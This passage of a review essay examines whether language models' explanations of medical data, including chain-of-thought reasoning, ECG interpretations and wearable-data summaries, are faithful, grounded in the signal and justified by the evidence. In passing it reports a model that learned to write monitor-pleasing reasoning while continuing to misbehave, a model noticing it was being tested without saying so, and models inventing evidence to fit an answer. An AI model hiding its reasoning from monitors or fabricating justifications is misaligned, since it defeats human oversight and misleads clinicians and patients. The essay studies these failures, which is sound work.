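Barez and colleagues conclude from such evidence that a chain of thought alone is not an explanation of a model's answer. They don't expect it to report every calculation. They want it to meet four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step would change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion really rests on the reasoning.
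- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause.
- **Soundness:** the steps follow proper standards, such as those of logic.

The first condition has the same weakness as Bolla and colleagues' score. Barez and colleagues say that a step violates it if removing the step has little effect because another route takes over. The two-of-three model would therefore fail for listing three findings, even though it used all three. Completeness is easier to defend, and it is the condition that the hint experiments test most directly.

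They also worry about how other researchers use chain of thought. With GPT-4o's help, they classified 1,000 recent papers on the subject and found that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that chain of thought reflects the model's computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short explanation has to leave things out, but what it includes may still describe part of the real process. They tested three small open models on general science and reasoning questions, adding hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The usual standard counts an explanation as unfaithful if the model follows the hint without mentioning it, and by that standard at least 80% of the explanations were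 unfaithful.

Replacing the chain of thought with dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one, so the written reasoning had often affected the answer.

They also asked each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of the explanations would mention the hint. For one model, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 attempts when the hint came from the professor. The chance can be this high even if a single explanation rarely mentions the hint. If each explanation has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A doctor normally reads one explanation and, at that rate, would miss the hint nine times out of ten. Extra attempts made little difference for these small models when the hint was hidden in formatting or in a pattern of black squares, which is closer to how a shortcut in medical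 data would look.

Their best evidence separates two ways a hint can affect the model's answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question x after reasoning c. Adding the hint changes the question to x′ and leads the model to write new reasoning, c′.

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint. If the probability rises to 40% when the researchers add the hint but keep the original reasoning, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If it is 35% when they remove the hint but keep the reasoning written with it, the indirect effect is 25 points. Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect of the professor's hint in all three models and all three question sets, using only explanations that didn't mention the hint. Their program for detecting mentions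 was unreliable, but their checks with dots and with deliberately "unlearned" steps gave similar results when they kept only explanations containing none of the hint's words.

This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help produce a model's answer. It doesn't help a reader much, though, because the reasoning can still leave out what shaped it. A doctor who recommends a drug without mentioning payments from its maker may give arguments that did sway them, but the patient would still want to know about the payments.

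Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate the problem, but that any notable unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Much of the dispute is about what the explanation is for. An incomplete account can still give a doctor ideas about what to check, and Barez and colleagues accept that stated reasoning can help people communicate with models and monitor them. But stated reasoning can't rule out that a model took a shortcut, because the model can take one without mentioning it.

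Both papers recommend combining stated reasoning with other tests. Training models to write better explanations can backfire. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning but continued to misbehave.

### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers a network calculates while it processes an input. This is how researchers discovered the lookup route in the addition example. In another case, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps led to 4, but the activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up a value to fit.

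Individual activations in a language model rarely have a recognisable meaning, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at which inputs trigger each pattern and name it if they can.

Some researchers have begun to apply this method to body signals. *CADENCE* (2026) uses it to look for physiological concepts inside a model trained on ECGs. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) compares six ECG models by how well the autoencoder's patterns reproduce the activations, how well single patterns match clinical concepts, and whether the same patterns return when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. The last measure matters because a pattern that appears in only one training run may reflect the autoencoder more than the ECG model. The models ranked differently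 depending on the measure.

*From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) examined a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. The patterns it found suggested that the model's predictions relied largely on how quickly the sound changed and how noise-like it was in the quieter parts of a recording. Those qualities could come from the disease, or partly from the room and the microphone, and a doctor could at least ask which. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a case study of a brain-signal model, makes no clinical claims and does not propose using its patterns for decisions about individuals.

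As with the recording devices in *PhysioTRACE*, finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. To test that, researchers have to switch the pattern off and see whether the output changes. Redundancy is a problem here too, because another part of the network may take over.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations directly into sentences. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes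 registered that it was being tested without saying so in its output.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description could mislead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. A doctor would need similar confirmation before believing a description that mentioned "short sleep".

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to understand models' mechanisms completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder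 to monitor than an earlier model's. If this continues, the tests on 2025 models could understate how much stated reasoning leaves out.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Others are more hopeful about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons even in very large models. If that is right, researchers may not need a second network to interpret the first, but they would still have to work out how those neurons combined to produce a particular sentence about a particular patient.

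Only the company can examine a closed model's activations, as with its gradients. The four studies of body signals cover models that represent or classify recordings, and none traces a signal through to a sentence such as "Poor sleep probably triggered it."

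## Whether ECG explanations match the recorded trace

Nobody can yet trace how a language model gets from a heart signal to a sentence about it, but anyone with the recording can check whether the sentence describes the signal correctly. This check tests whether the explanation is grounded in the recording, but not whether it is faithful to the model's computation.

The ECG suits this test well because guidelines specify which intervals and wave shapes support a diagnosis. On standard ECG paper, each small square represents 40 milliseconds and a tenth of a millivolt, so a doctor can measure most findings with a ruler. Suppose a model reads the 62-year-old's ECG and reports atrial fibrillation because the beats are irregular and there are no P waves, the small waves that the upper chambers normally produce. The doctor can check both claims in a minute. Medicine has far fewer rules for interpreting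 a wrist PPG, so a model that misdescribes ECGs would probably describe pulse waves no better.

### Four findings for one diagnosis

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on over 6,400 cases covering 17 diagnoses, which don't include atrial fibrillation. The ECGs come from PTB-XL and from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a collection of hospital recordings.

Each case begins with a yes-or-no question about the diagnosis. One example is left bundle branch block, in which a fault in the heart's wiring delays the left main pumping chamber. Whatever the model answers, it then has to go through the evidence:

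1. **Choose a criterion.** The model picks what to check from a list. The right choice here is the duration of the QRS complex.
2. **Say whether the finding is present.** The QRS complex is too long if it lasts at least 120 milliseconds.
3. **Locate and measure it.** The model picks the stretch of the recording that shows a long QRS complex, then picks its duration from five ranges, such as 130 to 140 milliseconds. For some findings it also has to name the leads, which record the heart from different angles.
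4. **Decide.** The model can answer yes, no or "further findings are required". The third answer is right at this point, because other disorders also lengthen the QRS complex.

The model then repeats these steps for three findings about the shape of the QRS complex, such as a notch in the leads that face the left side of the heart. This case has 19 questions after the initial one, compared with about 11 in the average case.

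Oh and colleagues took the correct answers from software that marks the waves, measures them and applies textbook rules. Three specialists checked 147 cases, and the researchers reviewed the others under the specialists' supervision. The researchers excluded noisy recordings and borderline values, such as a PR interval (the time from the start of the P wave to the QRS complex) of 205 milliseconds when the limit is 200. The models were therefore tested only on clear textbook cases.

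The table shows results for PTB-XL. ECG-R1 is a model that researchers trained specifically to interpret ECGs.

| | Initial diagnosis correct | Every step correct | Every step correct, softer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 11.3% |
| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

### What the strict score hides

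A model with a 6% completion rate may still get most individual steps right. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each step, it would pass all twelve only 0.8¹² ≈ 7% of the time. The completion rate alone can't distinguish a model that is fairly good at every step from one that fails completely at one kind of step.

The only mistake the softer rule allows is answering yes or no before there is enough evidence. It raises Gemini 3 Flash's score somewhat and ECG-R1's hardly at all, so answering too early is not the main problem.

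Two physicians also answered the questions for 73 of the PTB-XL cases. Both got 86.3% of the initial diagnoses right, and ECG-R1 got 84.9% on the same cases. But the physicians completed 56% and 71% of the chains, compared with 8% for ECG-R1. A reader who was right 97% of the time would complete about 72% of chains with eleven steps, so the strict score is demanding but achievable. Accuracy on each kind of question shows where the models fell behind:

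| Question | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6% | 93.4% |
| Which leads show it? | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Which stretch of the recording shows it? | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100% | 99.4% |
| What is the measured value? | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3% | 100% |
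| Is the diagnosis established? | 35.7% | 67.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% |

Random guessing would score 50% on whether a finding is present, about 25% on which stretch of the trace shows it, and 20% on the value. Gemini 3 Flash nearly always identified what to look for but was not much better than chance at detecting whether it was present. ECG-R1 was better at detecting findings but did only about as well as chance at locating them.

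ECG-R1's low score on the last question is partly due to the question format. Even when given every earlier answer, it often replied that further findings were required, and it got only 22.6% of the final decisions right. In a separate test that asked for a plain yes or no, it got about 90% right. Its narrow training may have hurt its other answers too. But the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the models' trouble with locating and measuring, because completion rates fell slightly when models could state times and values in their own words.

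The researchers then replaced each ECG with one from a patient with a different diagnosis. ECG-R1's accuracy on the initial question fell from 85.9% to 54.2%, so it does use the trace to diagnose. But Gemini 3 Flash still completed 5.4% of the chains, compared with 6.8% with the right ECG. It probably got some answers from general knowledge. For example, the textbook answer to a question about the lower wall of the heart is leads II, III and aVF.

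Oh and colleagues conclude that the models pick up the overall pattern of the trace but can't tie it to particular waves. If ECG-R1's accuracy held up in a doctor's own patients, the doctor could still reasonably use its diagnosis while ignoring its account of where in the trace the evidence is.

### Checking a written explanation with code

Models usually give doctors a paragraph rather than answers to a fixed list of questions. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-part method for checking such text. The first part, perception, checks whether the findings in the text are present in the signal. An AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 splits the explanation into separate findings, such as "inconsistent RR intervals" (uneven gaps between beats), then writes and runs code that looks for each one in the recording.

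The researchers first tested the checker on reports by cardiologists. It confirmed 83% of the individual findings, and every finding in 67% of the reports. When the researchers reversed descriptions, for example from "wide" to "narrow", it confirmed every finding in only 12% of the reports. Physicians reviewed a sample of the cases where the checker's results differed from the cardiologists' reports. They attributed 63% of these to the software that marks the waves and another 17% to errors in the cardiologists' reports.

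The models did worse than the cardiologists on all four tasks. The table gives the range across those tasks for models that received the ECG as an image, with the cardiologists' reports for comparison.

| | Individual findings confirmed | Explanations with every finding confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63–67% | 15–16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52–59% | 3–6% |
| Cardiologists' reports | 83% | 67% |

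The last column has the same weakness as the benchmark's strict score. An explanation with four findings, each with a 65% chance of being confirmed, would pass in full only 18% of the time. The middle column is fairer, but even there the checker couldn't confirm about a third of Gemini's findings. Some of those failures are the checker's mistakes, since it also rejected 17% of what cardiologists wrote.

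In one case, Claude correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited "deep QS complexes", a recognised sign that did not appear in the trace. Xu and colleagues take this to suggest that the model chose the diagnosis first and then made up evidence for it. That is plausible, but the model may also have misread the image and based its diagnosis on the mistake. Distinguishing the two would require changing the input, as in the faithfulness tests on medical text.

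The second part of the check, deduction, tests whether the findings support the diagnosis. Software removes the name of the diagnosis from the explanation and looks up the most similar entries in a database of diagnostic criteria. The score is the share of those entries that belong to the patient's true diagnosis. On heart rhythms, with five entries per explanation, Gemini scored 0.48, Claude 0.25 and OpenTSLM, a small model built for time series, 0.21. OpenTSLM sometimes had the opposite problem to Claude's, as when it correctly identified inverted T waves but failed to connect them, together with a tall QRS complex, to a thickened heart muscle.

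Across models and tasks, accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (0.70) and hardly at all with perception (0.18). Xu and colleagues argue that a model can therefore diagnose well without describing the signal correctly. The low correlation with perception supports this, although it comes from only five model set-ups on four tasks. The high correlation with deduction is weaker evidence, because the deduction score compares the explanation with the true diagnosis. A model that misreads a wave and reasons soundly from that error to the wrong disease gets a low deduction score, so part of the correlation comes from how deduction is scored.

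### How a model learns to recite

Large collections of ECGs usually include diagnoses but not a doctor's reasoning. Developers who want a model to explain its answers therefore often use another language model to write the explanations. According to Oh and colleagues, Llama 3 wrote the training examples for PULSE, the model for ECG images, without access to the signals. GPT-4o wrote OpenTSLM's reasoning from questions and answers.

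Suppose a recording is labelled "left bundle branch block". This disorder often produces notched R waves, so the model that writes the training text mentions them, even though this patient's R waves may be smooth. Another patient with the same label and a clear notch gets much the same text. Training rewards the new model for predicting the text, and detecting a notch doesn't help because the text mentions one either way. The easiest way for the new model to do well is to identify the diagnosis and list the features that usually accompany it.

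A common way of grading explanations misses this fault. A language model that never sees the ECG compares the new explanation with a reference explanation written by another language model. An invented notch can raise the score if the reference contains the same notch.

### What ECG-R1's training changed

ECG-R1 attempts to fix the training texts. Ordinary software first measured each recording, producing 14 series of values for each of the 12 leads, such as the duration of every QRS complex. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general language model, then wrote 30,000 explanations using these measurements and a procedure from an ECG textbook, with its thresholds and the order in which to check them. The model still had no access to the trace, but it had measurements from it, so two patients with the same diagnosis could get different explanations.

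In a further round of training, ECG-R1 earned rewards for a correct diagnosis and for mentioning the right evidence. DeepSeek picked out up to three short phrases from each of the six steps in the reference explanation. The reward for evidence was the average over the six steps of

reference phrases that appear in the model's text ÷ reference phrases for that step

If a step has three reference phrases and the model writes two of them, it scores 2/3 for that step. This part of the reward has no penalty for findings that aren't in the recording. A model could also earn much of it by guessing the diagnosis and writing the phrases that usually accompany it.

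*ECG-R1* reports that its model scored 80.6 for grounding in ECG features, compared with 65.3 for GEM, an earlier model. A language model had written GEM's training explanations from diagnoses and measurements, but without the textbook procedure. The extra round of rewards accounted for less than one point of the difference. DeepSeek wrote ECG-R1's training texts and also did the grading, so it may have favoured its own style, though the researchers had another model repeat the evaluation. Ratings by four cardiologists on 100 cases are better evidence. The cardiologists gave ECG-R1 4.34 out of 5 for freedom from medical errors, compared with 3.89 for GEM and 2.83 for GPT-5.1.

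In Oh and colleagues' results for the 73 PTB-XL cases, GEM chose the right criterion 60.4% of the time and ECG-R1 85.2%. Accuracy on whether a finding was present rose from 63.7% to 73.1%. But ECG-R1 was no better at locating findings, and its accuracy on measurements was only 29.9%, compared with GEM's 26.2%. On 74 MIMIC-IV-ECG cases, ECG-R1 did locate findings more often than GEM, 37.7% of the time compared with 26.9%, but the specialist did so 96.4% of the time. The two models also differ in design, so the training texts may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect from those texts, since a textbook procedure teaches a model what to check, but measurements in a text don't teach it where to look in an image.

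### Models released since

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, tested newer general-purpose models in August 2026. GPT-5.4's heart rate estimates were off by 6.5 beats per minute on average, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 8.4. Even the best general models were off by about 14 milliseconds on QRS duration, enough to turn a normal 108 ms into an abnormal 122 ms. Rates of invented findings ranged from 63% to 72% for the Claude, GPT and Qwen models. Gemini 3.1 Pro more often omitted findings, leaving out 64% of them.

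The researchers' own model, LuminaECG, is small but did much better. Its average error was 0.4 beats per minute for heart rate and 4.5 milliseconds for the QRS complex, and its rates of invented and omitted findings were both 21%. The researchers trained it on ECG images in which software had coloured the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves, paired with reports based on that software's measurements.

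Some of this advantage comes from the test. The values counted as correct came from the same kind of software as LuminaECG's training reports, so the model had learned to reproduce that software's measurements, including any errors. When Oh and colleagues tested NeuroKit2, a widely used program of this type, it found only 86% of the points where a QRS complex begins and 80% of those where one ends. Gao and colleagues also report that ECG-R1 identified just 1.1% of urgent findings on MIMIC-IV-ECG, yet it answered 80% of Oh and colleagues' initial questions correctly on the same dataset. A gap that large suggests that the scoring suited LuminaECG's report format.

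LuminaECG's training reports can also fail to match the trace, though the problem is milder. GPT-4o wrote them without seeing the trace. It was instructed to leave out details that the diagnosis and measurements didn't determine, but it was allowed to mention abnormal Q waves whenever the label was an old heart attack. Some patients' Q waves fade with time, so some reports probably describe waves that aren't in the trace.

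Older training texts also remain in use. *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a November model that keeps the leads separate so that it can find the ones relevant to a question. When the researchers altered the information from particular leads, the model's diagnoses changed in ways that mostly made anatomical sense, which is better evidence than an attribution map alone. But most of its training examples come from the collection that Llama 3 wrote for PULSE, and the four main benchmarks score its answers, not whether the findings it describes are present in the trace. None of these studies covers the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, which may read ECGs better.

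### Deleting what the measurements don't support

A developer can also check a report before anyone reads it. In *RAG-TRACE*, Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini (2026) had language models write reports on 1,083 PTB-XL patients, with and without diagnostic criteria that software retrieved from a small library. Retrieval added unsupported claims, although it is often used to prevent invented facts. With retrieval, 46.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports applied at least one criterion that the patient's measurements contradicted or could not test.

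Almost all of the 647 criteria that the researchers' checking program removed were untestable, and the measurements contradicted only eight. The library included entries on blood tests and paper speed, which no ECG measurement can confirm. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, applied 211 criteria that the measurements contradicted, so the check matters more for some models than for others.

The program removed every unsupported criterion but did not change the diagnoses. By the researchers' main measure, 10.1% of GPT-4.1-mini's reports contained a diagnosis that the experts had not made, both before and after the check. In the 62-year-old's report, a similar program might find clear P waves and delete the sentence saying that there are none, yet leave the mistaken diagnosis of "atrial fibrillation" in place. It would be safer to flag the diagnosis whenever the program deletes a finding that supported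 it, and ask someone to read the trace.

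## Whether wearable data can support the causes that models name

Nobody can find a cause in a week of watch data the way a doctor can look for P waves on an ECG. The 62-year-old's watch measured movement and pulse, but not whether they drank at a wedding on Friday, had an infection coming on or took a new cold remedy, any of which can contribute to an irregular pulse. The message might also have cause and effect backwards, since an irregular heartbeat can keep someone awake.

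Suppose researchers could follow the model's whole computation, and found that it named poor sleep as the cause because it read the nights as short and its training texts link short sleep to atrial fibrillation. The explanation would be faithful, and if the nights really were short, it would also be grounded. The wearer would still have no good reason to believe that poor sleep was the cause, because nothing in the data favours sleep over the wedding.

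*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term epistemic overreach for an explanation that implies more than the available sensor evidence can justify. A true explanation can still overreach. If poor sleep did trigger the irregular pulse, the message would be correct by luck, because the sensor evidence was not enough to support it.

### An audit of 14,922 explanations

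Zhu and colleagues measured how often models' explanations go beyond the data, using three studies of American college students (StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience). Much of the data came from phones rather than watches. They selected days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. If the daily figures followed a bell curve, about one day in six would fall that low, so some of these drops may have had no particular cause.

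They gave 829 such days to three small models: Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Each model explained each day with three levels of evidence:

1. Activity, sleep and mood over three days, ending with the bad day.
2. The same, plus signs of social contact and phone use, such as calls, conversations or screen time.
3. All of that, plus context such as location and the academic calendar. For StudentLife, this included the student's own classes and deadlines.

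The study also used two prompts. The open prompt asked what may have contributed to the bad day. The bounded prompt added instructions to use only the listed evidence, admit gaps and propose no cause that the model couldn't trace to the data. Three models, three levels and two prompts make 18 explanations for each day, or 14,922 in total.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each explanation. Three were about unsupported causes, three about missing information, three about excessive confidence, three about unsupported diagnoses or states of mind, and four about the order of events. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

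| Dataset | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Flagged items per explanation, open and bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 0.168 | 0.098 | 2.7 and 1.6 |
| GLOBEM | 0.139 | 0.083 | 2.2 and 1.3 |
| CollegeExperience | 0.142 | 0.090 | 2.3 and 1.4 |

A score of 0.168 means that an average explanation had about 2.7 flagged items out of 16 (0.168 × 16). The four questions about the order of events pulled every score down, because the models almost never confused that order. The judge flagged 30% to 39% of the items on causes under the open prompt, and 23% to 26% of those on confidence. Several flagged items can come from the same mistake, since a single sentence attributing a bad day to stress can count as an unsupported cause, a speculative mechanism and an overstated certainty.

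### Why more evidence and careful wording didn't solve the problem

Extra evidence barely changed the average for StudentLife, where the open-prompt scores at the three evidence levels were 0.170, 0.167 and 0.168. In GLOBEM the average fell from 0.164 to 0.125, but Llama accounts for about nine-tenths of that improvement. Its score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016, while Qwen's fell from 0.177 to 0.144 and GPT-5 nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215. Llama may have used the evidence more carefully, but a small model given a long record might also just list the figures, and an explanation that names no cause is unlikely to be flagged.

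Zhu and colleagues suspect that StudentLife's richer records made plausible stories easier to write. If a student hardly moved two days before a deadline, stress is an obvious explanation, but the calendar records only the deadline. More data helps identify a cause if it measures that cause or rules out others. A calendar entry for Friday's wedding would make alcohol a plausible cause of the 62-year-old's irregular pulse, but it would not show whether they drank.

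The bounded prompt worked much better for some models than others. It cut GPT-5 nano's scores by about 60% in each dataset, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. Llama's scores rose slightly at the two richer levels in GLOBEM but stayed very low.

A model can word a claim cautiously and still have no evidence for it. The bounded prompt recommended phrases such as "may suggest", but Zhu and colleagues count "may suggest stress" as overreach if nothing in the record points to stress.

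That standard is debatable, because both prompts asked what *may* have contributed, and doctors routinely list possible causes. But they normally list several and then try to rule some out. If the message says only that poor sleep may have triggered the irregular pulse, the reader gets one candidate and no reason for choosing it over alcohol or an infection, which may equally have been the trigger.

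The finding that the bounded prompt usually helps is more reliable than the exact scores. Two of the researchers independently rated 100 explanations and agreed on whether there was any overreach in only 75% of them. Their scores differed by 0.091 on average, more than the difference of 0.052 to 0.070 between the two prompts. Random disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias wouldn't, and Zhu and colleagues don't report how often Claude agreed with the human raters. Claude might also have favoured the cautious style that the bounded prompt produces. Larger models might overreach less or write more elaborate stories. No clinicians explained the same days, so the audit can't show whether a doctor would have done better.

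### Readings that are wrong before the model receives them

The audit compared each explanation with the record and treated the record as correct. In one of its printed examples, a GLOBEM student's day was classed as a poor-sleep day with 25.67 hours of sleep, which is more than a day contains. The record also put this 2.03 standard deviations below the student's average. If both numbers describe the same measurement, the student's usual recorded sleep was even longer, and the software had probably miscalculated it for weeks. GPT-5 nano still suggested possible reasons for the bad night. The judge flagged six of the 16 items, but none of the 16 covers whether the reading is possible.

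Missing wear time is harder to spot because the result can look normal. *From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2024) includes GPT-4's analysis of another GLOBEM student, who had apparently slept 75 minutes one night and 514 minutes on another. GPT-4 wrote that erratic sleep can indicate stress or anxiety. A tracker whose battery died 75 minutes after the student fell asleep could also produce the 75-minute figure.

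Software can catch some of these gaps. AskWearables, by Kodathala and colleagues, does its calculations in ordinary code. It counts the hours with data each day and compares them with the hours expected, 12 for steps and 16 for heart rate. A day with less than 60% of those hours (about seven for steps) doesn't count towards the wearer's baseline. This prevents a day when the watch was charging from being mistaken for a day when the wearer barely moved. But people may also take their watches off because they feel ill, so the excluded days could be the ones a doctor most wants to know about.

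Even a complete and accurate reading may be a poor stand-in for something nobody measured. Kim, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data*, used AI agents to search three sets of wearable data for signs of depression and other conditions. In one set, people whose sleep varied more in length tended to have more symptoms of depression, with a correlation of 0.252. In another, GLOBEM, the correlation between depression symptoms and variation in when people fell asleep was 0.126. Squaring these figures gives a rough estimate of how much the sleep and depression rankings overlap, about 6% and 2%. Kim and colleagues present such links as hypotheses for researchers to test, and the links are far too weak to explain why one student felt low on a particular day.

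Some sensors are also less accurate for some people than for others. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much red and infrared light the tissue absorbs, and it tends to read too high on darker skin. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared hospital oximeter readings with blood samples. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, and a watch may not have the same error as a hospital device. But a language model that receives "oxygen 94%" cannot detect such an error from the number. It could correctly reason that 94% is not dangerously low, and therefore reassure someone who needs urgent care.

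This bias doesn't necessarily extend to heart rate, although the sensors use similar optics. A 2020 study of wearable heart-rate sensors by Bent and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, but larger errors during activity. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) cites this study and warns that sensor faults can cause both false alarms and missed abnormalities.

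### Correct reasoning from a wrong reading

Suppose the 62-year-old asks whether anything has changed this year, and the model reasons as follows:

1. Resting heart rate averaged 58 beats a minute until June and 65 since then.
2. A lasting rise of seven beats can go with illness, lower fitness or poor sleep.
3. The wearer has also slept less since June.
4. Poor sleep may therefore have contributed to the rise, and the wearer should mention it to a doctor.

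The model's arithmetic is right, its medical knowledge is reasonable, and its conclusion is cautious, but the wearer's heart rate hasn't changed. The readings rose because the wearer bought a new watch in June, and it reads seven beats per minute higher than the old one on the same wrist.

The usual checks on explanations would miss that the rise began on the day the watch changed. The explanation passes a test of faithfulness because it would disappear if a developer changed 65 back to 58. It is also grounded, because every figure it cites is in the record. Ordinary code can detect that the two changes coincided if the record names the device, as AskWearables does with its separate baselines.

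### Tests of consumer health assistants

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave an early version of ChatGPT Health ten years of his Apple Watch data. The chatbot advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a reprint of his column. When Fowler had it chart the figures, they swung widely whenever he got a new watch.

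Fowler also asked for a grade for heart health and longevity, and got an F. With medical records added, the heart health grade rose to a D. Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F and considered Fowler's risk of a heart attack very low. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the chatbot's analysis "baseless". Much of the analysis depended on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise. The watch only estimates VO2 max, which takes a treadmill and a mask to measure properly. Independent researchers have found the watch's estimates to be 13% too low on average.

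When Fowler repeated the question, ChatGPT's grade ranged from F to B. Anthropic's Claude gave grades from C to B−. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the swings, and that ChatGPT might weigh the connected data slightly differently in each conversation. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary. More consistent answers would be an improvement, but an F would still have been wrong if a chatbot had given it every time.

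This was one person's experience in January 2026, so it doesn't show how well the current product works. Asking for a letter grade also forces a model to combine very different measurements into one verdict. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the release to US users in July and said it built on feedback from early testers. Fowler did like using the chatbot for narrower questions, such as how activity levels had changed after Fowler had children, and the watch had recorded the data needed to answer that one.

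Reports on Google's products are also mostly anecdotal, so they can identify a problem but not show how common it is. In a November review, *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026*, Boxall (2026) found that the new health-tracking features could sometimes do more harm than good and were no help when talking to a professional. TechRadar's *Nonstop lies from the AI* reports complaints from Fitbit users that the redesigned Google Health app makes things up.

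Researchers have begun to run more systematic tests. Narayanswamy and colleagues had clinicians grade a health agent's answers on criteria that included justifiability and harm. The agent received predictions from other AI models along with the wearable data, so an answer could follow logically from a wrong prediction. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) uses blinded ratings to compare a model's replies about glucose-sensor data with clinicians' replies. It notes that most earlier studies of wearable data assessed the AI's output alone or compared it with guidelines. Such studies can find faults in a model's answer but cannot show whether a clinician would have avoided them.

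### What clinicians do with summaries of sensor data

Englhardt and colleagues originally set out to detect depression by giving language models 28 days of phone and wearable data. The best result was 55 of 90 cases correct (61.1%). Guessing would get about 45, since half the cases had high scores on a questionnaire for depression and anxiety. The researchers became more interested in the text the models wrote while classifying the cases, and showed it to eight mental health professionals in live sessions with GPT-4.

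The clinicians liked having specific dates to ask about, such as a night with very little sleep, because a date can help a patient remember. Several imagined exploring the data with the patient during a session. They didn't want the model to apply diagnostic labels, and one thought it might do less harm if it offered "questions for a therapist to ask instead of conclusions". Another worried about glancing at GPT-4's analysis before an appointment and treating it as the answer.

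Newer models haven't removed that worry. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals in cardiac rehabilitation and exercise counselling to review a year of data for each of several invented patients. They saw some patients' charts with a language model's summaries and others without. Fifteen valued the summaries, and many read the summary first and then checked particular charts. They rated the workload slightly lower with summaries (24.5 against 27.4), but the difference could easily be due to chance. On average, they rated their trust in the summaries 4.27 out of 5.

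That trust was mostly deserved for simple figures. When the researchers compared averages in the summaries with the data, half were off by less than 0.5%. But an accurate average doesn't guarantee that the model has interpreted it correctly. One participant noticed that a summary had assigned a stage of high blood pressure to someone who didn't meet the cut-off.

Some participants wanted the summaries to point out relationships, such as whether blood pressure was worse in weeks with less exercise. Another participant trusted AI with averages but would probably not ask it for correlations. That caution seems wiser for now. Software had generated these patients' records partly at random, so a link between exercise and blood pressure in them might have meant nothing. Real patients' records can contain coincidences too, and a doctor who reads about one in a fluent summary could easily mistake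 it for cause and effect.

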